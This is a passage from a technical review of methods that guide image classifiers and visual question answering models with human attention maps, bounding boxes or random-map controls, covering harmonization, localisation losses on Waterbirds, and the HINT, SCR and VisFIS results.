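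### Newer networks and the trade-off

In their 2025 review, Linsley and colleagues extended the comparison to hundreds of networks from a public library, including 111 that recognise ImageNet objects as accurately as people do and four that do better. As accuracy increased, the ClickMe match again rose and then fell. The peak moved from DenseNet121 to a ResNet50 trained on pictures altered to fool the network (adversarial training), which captured about half of the variance in the human maps.

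The new highest score doesn't necessarily mean that this ResNet50 relies more on the evidence humans use than DenseNet121 does. The review used smoothed gradients, which change the scores, and adversarial training tends to produce cleaner gradients. In his thesis, Fel also describes a link between robustness to small changes and human-looking explanations in networks that weren't trained on human maps and whose output can't change faster than their input.

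The review also found that the amount of training data and the training method were related to how well a network matched people, but only among the less accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues take this to mean that scaling up networks for accuracy no longer makes them more human-like. They describe harmonization as proof that networks can become better models of primate vision, but would rather find training data and learning rules that produce human-like vision without human maps.

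*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which comes partly from the same laboratory, varies a classifier's training objective while keeping its architecture and data fixed. The network learns only to predict labels when the setting α is 0, only which pictures are probable when α is 1, and both in between. It matched ClickMe best at α = 0.3, without any training on human maps, possibly because a network trained only on labels can succeed by using any local detail that predicts the class, while judging whether a whole picture is plausible requires attention to overall shape. In the study's other five comparisons with people, the best match came at higher values of α, up to 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. A network can therefore become more human-like in one respect and less so in another, and the ClickMe score measures only one of these respects.

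A related conflict appears in networks that view a picture through a series of small glimpses. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared the order and position of such glimpses with human eye movements on small photographs. Its score subtracts what a model would get by always looking at the centre, a correction that the ClickMe score lacks. The main network was more accurate than a variant with a different feature extractor (79.8% against 76.1%) but less human-like (0.064 against 0.080). An older design was worse on both counts, with 62.3% accuracy and a score of −0.041. As on ImageNet, the conflict arises among the better networks and doesn't hold in general.

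### Independent tests with human maps

The evidence that the harmonizer improves accuracy comes from the laboratory that invented it, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. Two studies by other researchers are close enough to replications to be informative.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) includes the control that the harmonizer study lacks. Knights fine-tuned only the attention layers of an ImageNet-trained ViT, using 10,000 pictures from the free-viewing data set Salicon. One part of the loss pulled the attention rollout towards the human map of each picture. The other kept the network's final internal representation close to the original. The control network was trained in the same way, but with the maps shuffled among the pictures.

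The network with the correct maps matched people better than both the original and the control did on all five measures Knights used. He also measured how much more attention per unit of area each network gave to animate things than to inanimate ones, and to small objects than to large ones.

| | Animate minus inanimate | Small minus large |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | +0.021 | −0.007 |
| Shuffled maps | +0.025 | −0.0004 |
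| Correct maps | +0.029 | +0.009 |
| People | +0.077 | +0.030 |

Shuffled maps produced half of the shift towards animate things and about 40% of the shift towards small objects, probably because people's maps have much in common across pictures, such as a concentration near the middle. Without this control, the whole shift would have seemed to come from knowing where people looked in each picture.

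Accuracy didn't change on ImageNet or on two harder sets with distorted pictures and unusual viewpoints. Knights presents this as human-like attention without a drop in accuracy, but the design made a change in either direction unlikely, because the final classification layer was frozen and the loss kept its input close to what it had been before. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether human maps could improve a network that learns from them from the start. All the signs of human-like attention also come from the rollout map that the loss had trained, and there was no test of the network's decisions like the one with partly revealed pictures.

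The same procedure failed on a ResNet-50. Its Grad-CAM maps became less similar to human maps, with the correlation falling from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy dropped from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes this to the lack of a separate attention mechanism in convolutional networks. Yet Fel and colleagues had improved both human alignment and accuracy in a ResNet50, using input gradients and training the whole network. The failure may therefore come from Knights's adaptation, which retrained only the last block of an already trained network.

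The other study, *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), also targets the input gradient. It uses photographs of birds and maps of where experts looked when identifying the species. During training, the maps set the strength of the adversarial changes to each part of the picture. Ordinary gradients highlighted the whole bird, whereas the experts focused on parts such as the head. As the changes grew stronger, the gradients overlapped more with the experts' gaze and accuracy fell, by an amount the study describes as reasonable. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the decline may have little to do with the gaze maps. Still, neither study found the increase in accuracy that Fel and colleagues reported.

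### Similarity judgements in place of image regions

AligNet, which Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues published in 2025, trains networks on a different kind of human judgement. People see three pictures and choose the odd one out, leaving the two they consider most alike. The researchers first adjusted a large vision model to reproduce these choices, then used it to generate similar choices for many more pictures, and trained other networks on the result. They report that these networks agreed better with people and did better on several tasks, some of them under distribution shift. No one marks any part of a picture, and the loss contains no attribution map, but the judgements can still discourage a network from relying on the background. Given a cow on grass, a horse on sand and a tractor on grass, most people would pick out the tractor, while a network that relies on the background would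 pick out the horse. Training corrects such a network without specifying which pixels caused the error. The harmonizer does specify where the evidence for "cow" should be, but it doesn't teach the network that a cow is more like a horse than a tractor.

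## Bounding boxes as explanations on VOC, COCO and Waterbirds

The harmonizer used maps painted by more than a thousand players. In 2023, Rao and colleagues tested whether bounding boxes, which take less effort to draw, are good enough to guide a network on ordinary photographs. They used PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two standard collections of everyday scenes. A picture often contains several kinds of object, and the network has to name them all. If people and bicycles often appear together, a network can learn to count a person as evidence for a bicycle. A box around the bicycle marks any part of the rider outside it as irrelevant.

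### Four losses on one small map

Rao and colleagues compared four explanation penalties, which they call localisation losses. Each compares the attribution map for one class with a mask $M$, which is 1 inside every box around an object of that class and 0 elsewhere. For a map with $N$ cells, the losses are

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_1:&\quad \frac1N\sum_i\lvert M_i-\hat A_i^+\rvert\\
\text{per-pixel cross-entropy}:&\quad -\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i\log \hat A_i^+\\
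\text{RRR*}:&\quad \sum_i(1-M_i)\,\hat A_i^2\\
\text{Energy}:&\quad -\frac{\sum_i M_iA_i^+}{\sum_i A_i^+}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $A^+$ is the map with its negative values set to zero, and the hat means the map is scaled to a maximum of 1. RRR* extends the RRR loss from input gradients to any attribution method. The scaling keeps a network from lowering RRR* just by shrinking all its attributions.

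For example, a map of 2 by 2 cells could have the values 4 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row, with a box covering the top row. Scaling turns the values into 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The L1 loss averages the differences from the mask, which are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and gives 0.25. Cross-entropy uses only the top row and gives −(log 1 + log 0.5)/2, or 0.35. RRR* uses only the bottom row and gives 0.5², or 0.25. The Energy loss is −0.75 because 6 of the 8 units of attribution are in the box. The table compares this map with three altered versions (a lower loss is better).

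| Top row (in the box) | Bottom row (outside) | L1 | Cross-entropy | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 2, 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0 | −1 |
| 4, 4 | 2, 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.80 |
| 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25 | infinite | 0 | −1 |

Removing the attribution outside the box (second row) minimizes RRR* and Energy but leaves cross-entropy unchanged. Filling the box evenly (third row) minimizes cross-entropy, even though a quarter of the original attribution is still on the background. L1 falls by the same amount with either change.

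The last row has a single bright spot inside the box, as we might expect from a network that recognises a cat by its face. This map gets a perfect score under RRR* and Energy. Its L1 score is no better than the original map's, and its cross-entropy is infinite because one cell in the box has no attribution. So L1 and cross-entropy push the network to spread its attribution evenly over the box, including any background there, while RRR* and Energy allow any distribution within the box.

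RRR* and Energy still differ in two ways. RRR* depends only on the attribution outside the box and is zero when there is none, while Energy also depends on the amount inside. Energy also counts only positive attribution, so background that lowers a class's score adds nothing to the loss. RRR* squares the attributions, so it penalises negative ones as well.

### Measuring whether the map moved

The Energy loss is the negative of the energy pointing game (EPG) score, an existing measure of attribution maps that gives the share of positive attribution inside the bounding box. The older pointing game checks only whether the brightest point is inside. A map spread evenly over the picture has an EPG score equal to the share of the picture that the box covers, so a high score means little if the box is large. Changes in the score on the same pictures are easier to interpret.

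Rao and colleagues also measured intersection over union (IoU), as in the test of GALA on COCO. IoU is the area shared by the highlighted region and the box, divided by the total area they cover. It requires a threshold for what counts as highlighted, and a small bright spot in a large box gets a low score.

They tested three versions of ResNet-50, all pretrained on ImageNet. For the ordinary version, they computed attributions by multiplying each input value by its gradient. The second, X-DNN, is the design that gives exact integrated gradients in one backward pass. The third is a B-cos network, whose output is a weighted sum of the picture's pixels, with weights it recomputes for every picture. Each weighted pixel is therefore that pixel's exact contribution to the output. In each network, they applied the penalty either to the attribution map for the input pixels or to a coarser one for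 the last convolutional layer.

No single model is best at both localisation and classification. The researchers trained each combination of network, layer and loss with three values of the penalty weight λ, and evaluated every saved version on validation images. They then kept the versions that no other version beat on all three of EPG, IoU and F1. F1 combines the share of named objects that are present with the share of present objects that the network named. The resulting curves show how much F1 falls as localisation improves. With so many versions to choose from, a gain of about one point may be partly luck.

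### Better maps, usually at some cost in F1

The Energy loss gave the best balance between EPG and F1 for every kind of network on both data sets, and L1 gave the best balance between IoU and F1 in nearly all cases. This is not very surprising, since the Energy loss is the EPG score and L1, like IoU, rewards a filled box. Rao and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, using a measure that neither loss directly optimizes. On the VOC test images that have exact object outlines, they measured how much of the attribution inside the box was on the object itself. Energy beat L1 on this measure in every configuration, as the 2-by-2 example would suggest.

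With guidance at the input, the type of network made a large difference. A B-cos network reached an EPG score of 71.7% (F1 79.4%), while the best EPG scores were 62.3% (F1 68.9%) for the X-DNN and 55.8% (F1 69.0%) for the ordinary network. The input maps of the X-DNN and the ordinary network are noisy, which probably makes them hard to train. At the last layer, where maps are coarser, guidance worked for all three networks.

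F1 generally fell as localisation improved, though there were exceptions among the X-DNNs and among ordinary networks guided at the last layer. One X-DNN gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1, and another gained 11.9 points of IoU and 1.4 points of F1. These are the largest accuracy gains that Rao and colleagues highlight on ordinary photographs, measured against the network before its additional training with the penalty.

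They attribute the trade-off to the test pictures coming from the same source as the training pictures. If riders accompany bicycles in both, a rider is useful evidence at test time too, and a network that can't use it has a harder task, as in the first row of the two-cue table. This explanation is plausible, but F1 would also fall if the penalty had disturbed training. To distinguish the two explanations, we need test pictures in which the context is misleading.

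### Few boxes, loose boxes and middle layers

Only some of the training pictures need boxes. With boxes for 25 VOC pictures, or 1% of the training set, the EPG score of a B-cos network rose by up to 23.0 points while F1 fell by 0.3. IoU improved much less, by 1.4 points, while F1 fell by 2.5. Boxes for 10% of the pictures worked about as well as boxes for all of them. With so few annotated pictures, the usual λ might have little effect because the penalty would hardly count in the total loss, so Rao and colleagues made λ for the Energy loss a hundred times larger.

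The Energy loss also works with loose boxes. Enlarging the training boxes by 10%, 25% or 50% hardly changed its results but made those with L1 markedly worse, since L1 also spreads attribution over the added background.

This test covers only boxes that are too large. There is reason to expect more harm from a box that is too small, such as one that cuts off the bird's head, because the model would be penalised for using good evidence. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) divided pictures of birds into a 16 by 16 grid and labelled each patch as bird or background. Accuracy fell only slightly when they counted every patch with at least one bird pixel as bird, but fell a lot when they counted only patches completely filled by the bird. The comparison is indirect, because they used the labels to cut birds out of pictures,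 not in an explanation penalty. Still, an annotator in doubt should probably draw the box too large.

Guiding a middle layer can also reduce training time, since computing its map needs only part of a backward pass. With a B-cos network, it made training 1.7 times faster and improved the EPG score of the input map about as much as guidance at the input did. The loss did not include the input map, so the penalty affected more than the map it was applied to. But both maps come from the same attribution method, so this is a weak check on whether the decision rule changed.

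### Waterbirds: when the background misleads

Unlike VOC and COCO, Waterbirds has misleading context. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues created it in 2020 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any of these four groups.

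Rao and colleagues used a harder version, Waterbirds-100, in which all training pictures show a bird on its usual background, so the labels alone don't favor a network that relies on the bird over one that relies on the background. They used boxes for 1% of the training pictures (about 48) and a single value of λ. They also removed birds on unusual backgrounds from the validation pictures, so that they couldn't choose a model by how well it handled them. The table gives the accuracy of a B-cos network on the test pictures, with the Energy loss applied at the input.

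| Test pictures | Without boxes | With boxes for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 37.2% | 40.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 43.4% | 56.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| All pictures | 68.7% | 71.2% |

The paper defines the worst group as waterbirds on land, so it reports the rise from 43.4% to 56.1% as the gain in worst-group accuracy. But the network did worse on landbirds on water, both before and after. If the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy, as is usual, worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. Overall accuracy rose by 2.5 points, partly because landbirds far outnumber waterbirds. With the L1 loss, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose to 51.1% and overall accuracy to 69.5%, while accuracy on landbirds on water barely changed, at 37.0%.

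The ordinary ResNet-50, guided with the Energy loss at its last layer, benefited more. Its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 56.1% on landbirds on water, from 53.7% to 60.7% on waterbirds on land, and from 70.8% to 78.1% overall. The B-cos network had the best maps on VOC but not the largest gain in accuracy on Waterbirds.

These are clear improvements, and accuracy on the usual combinations didn't fall. But the best of these networks still misclassified more than 40% of the landbirds on water. This experiment used few boxes and didn't tune λ, so more boxes or a better λ might help.

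### The same pictures with the opposite marking

Bird and background always agree in the Waterbirds-100 training set, so the same pictures and labels can also define a task of telling land from water. This allows a direct test of whether guidance changes the model's decision rule. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) introduced this reversed task, using maps from a vision-language model as guidance. Rao and colleagues repeated it with boxes, marking everything outside the box as relevant. The B-cos network's accuracy on its worst group, again waterbirds on land, rose from 56.6% to 62.8%, and its overall accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

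In pictures where bird and background conflict, an answer that matches the bird is wrong about the background. Subtracting the reversed accuracy from 100% therefore gives how often the network's answer matched the bird after people had marked the background. The table lists this figure for three networks trained with the Energy loss.

| Network and guided layer | Test pictures | Background marked | Nothing marked | Bird marked |
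|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | Landbirds on water | 29.8% | 37.2% | 40.4% |
| B-cos, input | Waterbirds on land | 37.2% | 43.4% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary, last layer | Landbirds on water | 40.6% | 39.6% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary, last layer | Waterbirds on land | 43.5% | 53.7% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary, input | Landbirds on water | 49.3% | 39.6% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary, input | Waterbirds on land | 47.6% | 53.7% | 47.9% |

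The B-cos network based its answer on the bird more often when the boxes marked the bird, and less often when they marked the background. This is good evidence that the marking changed the decision rule, since a network that had changed only its explanation map would have kept giving the same answers. The result also largely replaces a random-map control, because if the extra loss term had helped for reasons unrelated to its content, marking the background would not have made the network use the bird less often.

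For the ordinary network guided at its last layer, the pattern is nearly the same, except that marking the background had no real effect on landbirds on water. When this network was guided at its input, there was no sign that the content of the boxes steered it. On landbirds on water, it followed the bird more often with the background marked than with the bird marked, and on waterbirds on land it made no difference which was marked. Results varied by several points between runs, up to about 7 for this network, so the small differences mean little. The network's noisy input maps seem a likely reason that the boxes didn't steer it, and the original RRR loss penalises this same kind of map.

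### Group labels instead of maps

Most work on Waterbirds uses no maps. The best-known method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), uses labels for which of the four groups each training picture belongs to. It gives more weight during training to the group with the highest loss, which keeps the 56 waterbirds on land from having too little influence. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds as 91.4%, with a mean of 93.5%. JTT, which trains a second network with more weight on the pictures the first one misclassified, reaches a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% and needs group labels only for the validation pictures.

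These figures are far above the 56.1% of the box-guided ResNet-50, but they come from the easier version of the task, in which a model can learn from 240 training pictures that the background doesn't always match the bird. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of several methods that Roder and Schweighofer trained with and without these pictures.

| Method | Extra information | With the 240 pictures | Without them |
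|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | none | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | group labels | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | a set balanced across groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Altered pictures (Chang and colleagues, 2021) | a mask for every picture | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | patch labels for 287 pictures | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Without the 240 pictures, Group DRO did worse than training on labels alone. Only two groups remain, a network that follows the background gets both right, and there is no neglected group left to give more weight to. DFR, which retrains only the last layer on a balanced set, has the same problem. Maps and masks still work here because they add something that the training pictures don't contain. (Group DRO's 82.2% is lower than the 91.4% above, probably in part because Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by ordinary validation accuracy, without looking at the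 groups.)

Methods that don't use boxes can also improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares several that need neither maps nor group labels. Training on labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 46.4%. CVaR DRO, which concentrates on the pictures with the highest loss, gave 58.0%, and LfF, which trains one network to be biased and a second on the pictures that are difficult for the first, gave 61.5%. LfF therefore gained about 15 points without any marked pictures, close to the 16.5 points that the ordinary ResNet-50 gained from boxes. The starting points differ by 7 points, so I would not rank the methods on these figures.

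### The same effort spent on new pictures

The last two rows of the table above have more in common with the masks of Heo and colleagues than with an explanation penalty, because both methods use the markings to make new training pictures. AutoBackSwap, the method of Roder and Schweighofer, works in three steps:

1. Train a small network on the 287 labelled pictures to separate bird from background, and apply it to the whole training set.
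2. Fill the hole that each bird leaves in its background.
3. Paste birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds and train the classifier on the results.

The quality of the filling matters little. Using the picture's average colour instead of a generative model lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, needed even fewer pictures. They made pairs of pictures that show the same bird on land and on water. Before each ordinary training step, an extra step makes the network's internal evidence for the two pictures more similar. If the network still gives different answers for too many pairs, the method makes the ordinary step smaller. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100 was 83.9% with 40 pairs and 86.3% with 124 pairs; on the reversed task, it was 86.7%. Rao and colleagues had boxes for about 48 pictures, so the number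 of marked pictures can't explain the gap between 56.1% and 83.9%.

A better explanation is that a pair includes a waterbird on land, which is otherwise missing from the training data, while a box only marks where the bird is. Each pair does require a clean cut-out, which takes more work than a box. Waterbirds also suits these methods unusually well because its test pictures were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so swapping backgrounds in training nearly reproduces the test set.

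The advantage is smaller where the shortcut can't be cut out. In a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. Surner and colleagues used an image generator to change the apparent gender while keeping the hair colour, but the generated pictures also changed in other ways. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, while JTT, which uses no pairs, reached 81.1%. A bounding box would hardly do better, because hair and face are close together and hairstyle is itself related to gender.

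Standard Waterbirds has little room left for improvement. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) combines generated backgrounds with Group DRO and reaches a worst-group accuracy of 92.5%, about a point above Group DRO alone. Accuracy still varies between methods on Waterbirds-100, which is also difficult for large pretrained models. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, on the test images without training it on the task. Its worst-group accuracy was 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background, and much lower without that instruction.

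A network can be highly accurate on the difficult groups even if its map doesn't cover the whole bird. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes example Grad-CAM maps from a network trained with Group DRO, and these highlight only some parts of the bird. Such a map would have a high EPG score but a low IoU, so the L1 loss would penalise it for leaving most of the box empty, while the Energy loss would not.

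## Visual question answering and the test with random maps

Reversing the marking on Waterbirds tested whether its content mattered. Researchers in visual question answering had already run a more extreme test in 2020, replacing the human maps with random numbers. Two methods that had gained eight or nine points with human maps gained just as much with the random ones.

### Guessing the answer from the question

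In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color are the bananas?", and picks an answer from a long fixed list. An answer counts as fully correct if at least three of the ten people who were asked the question gave it.

The question alone often suggests the answer. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, note that "tennis" is the answer to about 40% of questions beginning with "what sport", so models learn to answer "tennis" whatever the picture shows. A test set with the same answer frequencies can't expose this shortcut.

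Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CPv2 (CP stands for "changing priors") in 2018 to expose models that guess answers from the question alone. They redistributed the questions of VQAv2, a standard dataset, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test. Models that guess from the question therefore do badly.

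Most of the experiments use a model called UpDn. An object detector first finds up to 36 regions in the picture and represents each as a list of numbers. The model then uses the question to give each region an attention weight, and predicts an answer from the weighted regions and the question. The human importance maps come from the VQA-HAT dataset, where people saw a blurred picture and sharpened the parts they needed to answer the question. The maps cover only about 6% of the VQA data.

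### HINT: ranking regions as people do

In 2019, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, in *Taking a HINT*, introduced Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, or HINT. It takes a model that has already trained on labels and continues training as follows:

1. Give each region $r$ a human score $s_r = E_{\text{in}}/(E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}})$, where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the average values of the human map inside and outside the region.
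2. Compute the region's importance to the model, $\alpha_r=\sum_i \partial o/\partial P^r_i$, where $o$ is the score of the correct answer and $P^r_i$ are the numbers that describe the region.
3. Find every pair of regions that the model and people rank in opposite order, and add $|\alpha_r-\alpha_{r'}|$ to the explanation penalty for each.
4. Add the label loss, multiplied by 10, and update all the weights.

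For example, people might give three regions scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, while the model's importances are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The model ranks the first region below both others, so the penalty is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The second and third regions are in the right order and add nothing. HINT compares rankings because the human scores lie between 0 and 1 while the gradients have no fixed scale.

Applying the same penalty to the attention weights did not improve VQA-CPv2 accuracy, which was 39.4% with the penalty and 39.5% without it. Selvaraju and colleagues checked both kinds of map by hiding image regions and measuring how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights, so a model can evidently attend to the right region and still base its answer on the question rather than the image.

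### SCR: stopping a region from supporting the wrong answer

A model can also rely on the right region and still give the wrong answer. Bedrooms are the most common rooms in the training data, so models often mistake a bathroom for a bedroom, even though people would recognise it by its sink. Self-critical reasoning (SCR), the method of Wu and Mooney, tries to prevent the sink from supporting "bedroom":

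1. Choose six regions that probably include the relevant one. They can come from the VQA-HAT maps or from the nouns in people's written explanations.
2. Penalise the model if regions outside this set influence the correct answer more than the most influential region inside it, $v^*$.
3. Take up to five wrong answers that the model scores above the correct one, and penalise the model if $v^*$ supports them more than the correct answer.

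With $S(a,v)$ for the gradient-based influence of region $v$ on answer $a$, and $a^*$ for the correct answer, the penalty in the third step is

$$L_{\text{crit}}=\sum_{a}w(a)\big(S(a,v^*)-S(a^*,v^*)\big)$$

The weight $w(a)$ is small for a wrong answer that means almost the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

On VQA-CPv2, the published accuracy is 46.7% for HINT and 49.5% for SCR. UpDn alone scored 39.5% and 39.7% in the original papers and 40.1% in a later replication. On VQAv2, where the answer frequencies don't shift, SCR lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 62.2%. HINT raised it from 62.9% to 63.4% in its own paper, but UpDn alone scored 64.4% in the later replication, higher than both methods.

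The original results gave some reason to doubt that the human maps caused the gains. HINT raised the rank correlation between the model's importances and the human scores only from 0.007 to 0.06. SCR reached 48.5% without human explanations when it chose regions using the nouns in the question and answer, although these regions included more than half of the objects that people had indicated. Almost all of SCR's gain came on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.4%. Accuracy fell by one percentage point on counting questions and rose by only two on all remaining questions.

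### The same training with meaningless maps

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with three kinds of wrong map. The first kind reversed the human scores, so that irrelevant regions ranked highest. The second gave each region a random score between 0 and 1 and kept it throughout training. The third drew new random scores in every epoch, so the model had no consistent target. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

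| Training | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, training | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no maps | 84.0% | 40.1% | 83.4% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.7% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 73.5% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 73.0% | 59.5% |
| HINT, redrawn random | 71.9% | 48.1% | 72.9% | 59.4% |
| SCR, human explanations | 75.9% | 49.1% | 77.9% | 61.3% |
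| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 74.1% | 59.1% |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0% | 49.1% | 78.0% | 61.4% |
| SCR, redrawn random | 69.6% | 49.2% | 78.1% | 61.5% |

On the VQA-CPv2 test, the versions of each method differ by no more than 0.2 points, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The versions also get mostly the same questions right and wrong. HINT with human maps and HINT with wrong maps are either both right or both wrong on 90–92% of questions, compared with 84% for HINT and the baseline.

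The human maps did change the model's importance scores a little. The rank correlation between the model's scores and people's was 0.10 when HINT used human maps, 0.05 when it used fixed random maps and 0.01 without HINT. But even with human maps, the region that most influenced a correct answer was outside the three most relevant ones in 70% of cases for HINT and 80% for SCR.

The effect of human explanations on SCR also differed by question type. On questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human explanations and 45.1% with random scores, compared with 47.2% for the baseline. On yes/no questions, it did better with random scores (74.7%) than with human explanations (70.3%). The content of the explanations may therefore have helped slightly on the questions that are hardest to guess, but it can't account for the large overall gain.

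### Forgetting the answer frequencies

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation. They think the penalty interferes with what the model learned from the training data, including how often each answer occurs, and that losing this information helps on a test set where it is misleading. The information is still useful on VQAv2, so losing it lowers accuracy there.

A model can gain accuracy on yes/no questions just by no longer relying on the answer frequencies in training. Suppose "no" is correct for 70% of these questions in training but 30% in the test. A model that always answers "no" would score 30% on the test, while random guessing would score about 50%, a gain of 20 points without using the picture. The baseline's yes/no accuracy was 41.1%, below what guessing would give. HINT and SCR exceeded 65% even with random scores in place of human maps, so these models probably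 either used visual evidence that the frequencies had outweighed or switched to favouring "yes".

If the account is right, a penalty without any maps should work too. Shrestha and colleagues tested one that trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero:

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(\hat y,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(\hat y,0)$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, treats each possible answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. The first term is the label loss, and the second penalises any score above zero, even for the correct answer. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9% accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 test, about the same as SCR, and applying it to all of them gave 48.2%.

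It is less clear how this weakens the influence of answer frequencies. If an answer is correct for a share $q$ of similar questions, the combined loss is lowest when its score is $q/(1+\lambda)$. All scores shrink by the same factor, so a model that fully minimised this loss would rank the answers as before, with the most frequent first. The gain therefore probably comes from disturbing a trained model for a few epochs.

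Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a model that used the picture would improve on the training questions as well as the test questions, so they take the fall in training accuracy as evidence against HINT and SCR. But answer frequencies are a useful cue in training, and removing a useful cue lowered accuracy in the two-cue example, so training accuracy could fall even if the model used the picture. Their experiment with random maps is much stronger evidence, because those maps gave the same gain even though they contained nothing to learn.

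### VisFIS and maps whose content matters

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, set out to find a method that passes the random-map test. They add four objectives to the label loss:

- **Sufficiency:** the model should give the correct answer when it receives only the regions people marked as important.
- **Uncertainty:** it should spread its probability evenly over all answers when it receives only unimportant regions.
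- **Invariance:** the attribution of unimportant regions should be zero.
- **Alignment:** the model's attribution should point in the same direction as the human scores, as measured by cosine similarity.

The first two methods hide regions by replacing their descriptions with a constant, so they train the model on altered inputs, much as Heo and colleagues did with pictures. The last two are explanation penalties on the input gradient.

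Ying and colleagues used three data sets: CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with an exact mask for each question; GQA, which has photographs with questions generated from object annotations; and VQA-HAT. For each data set, they made an ordinary test set and one with shifted answer frequencies. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on the ordinary test, then on the shifted one. The VQA-HAT column excludes yes/no and counting questions.

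| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% / 36.8% | 51.8% / 31.8% | 37.5% / 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden, no maps | 71.7% / 39.1% | 51.6% / 31.7% | 38.0% / 29.3% |
| HINT | 71.3% / 38.0% | 51.4% / 32.0% | 36.9% / 27.4% |
| SCR | 71.5% / 37.3% | 51.5% / 31.6% | 37.2% / 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 72.8% / 43.8% | 54.8% / 34.9% | 38.8% / 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random maps | 69.7% / 33.3% | 49.8% / 29.9% | 37.2% / 27.5% |

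VisFIS improved accuracy on all six tests, but with random maps it did worse than training on labels alone. Its gain was smaller with LXMERT, a pretrained transformer, at about one point on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test. HINT and SCR no longer gave a clear gain on any test. One possible reason is that Ying and colleagues tuned the penalty weights on questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set, where relying less on those frequencies brings no benefit.

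Outperforming the random version is only limited evidence that human maps help, because random maps can damage the model. With them, the sufficiency objective often hides the region a question is about and still trains the model to give the correct answer. The method in the second row is a fairer comparison, because it uses no maps and hides different regions each time. VisFIS beat it by 4.7 points on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test and by about 2 to 3 points on the other two shifted tests, so the human maps did contribute.

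Ying and colleagues then randomised the maps for one objective at a time. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, accuracy fell from 43.8% with correct maps to 36.7% when they did this for sufficiency, 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty. For invariance, the objective closest to the RRR loss of Ross and colleagues, it was 44.2%, so correct maps for that objective added nothing here beyond what the other three supplied. Correct maps mattered most for sufficiency, though part of that drop must come from hiding regions the model needed.

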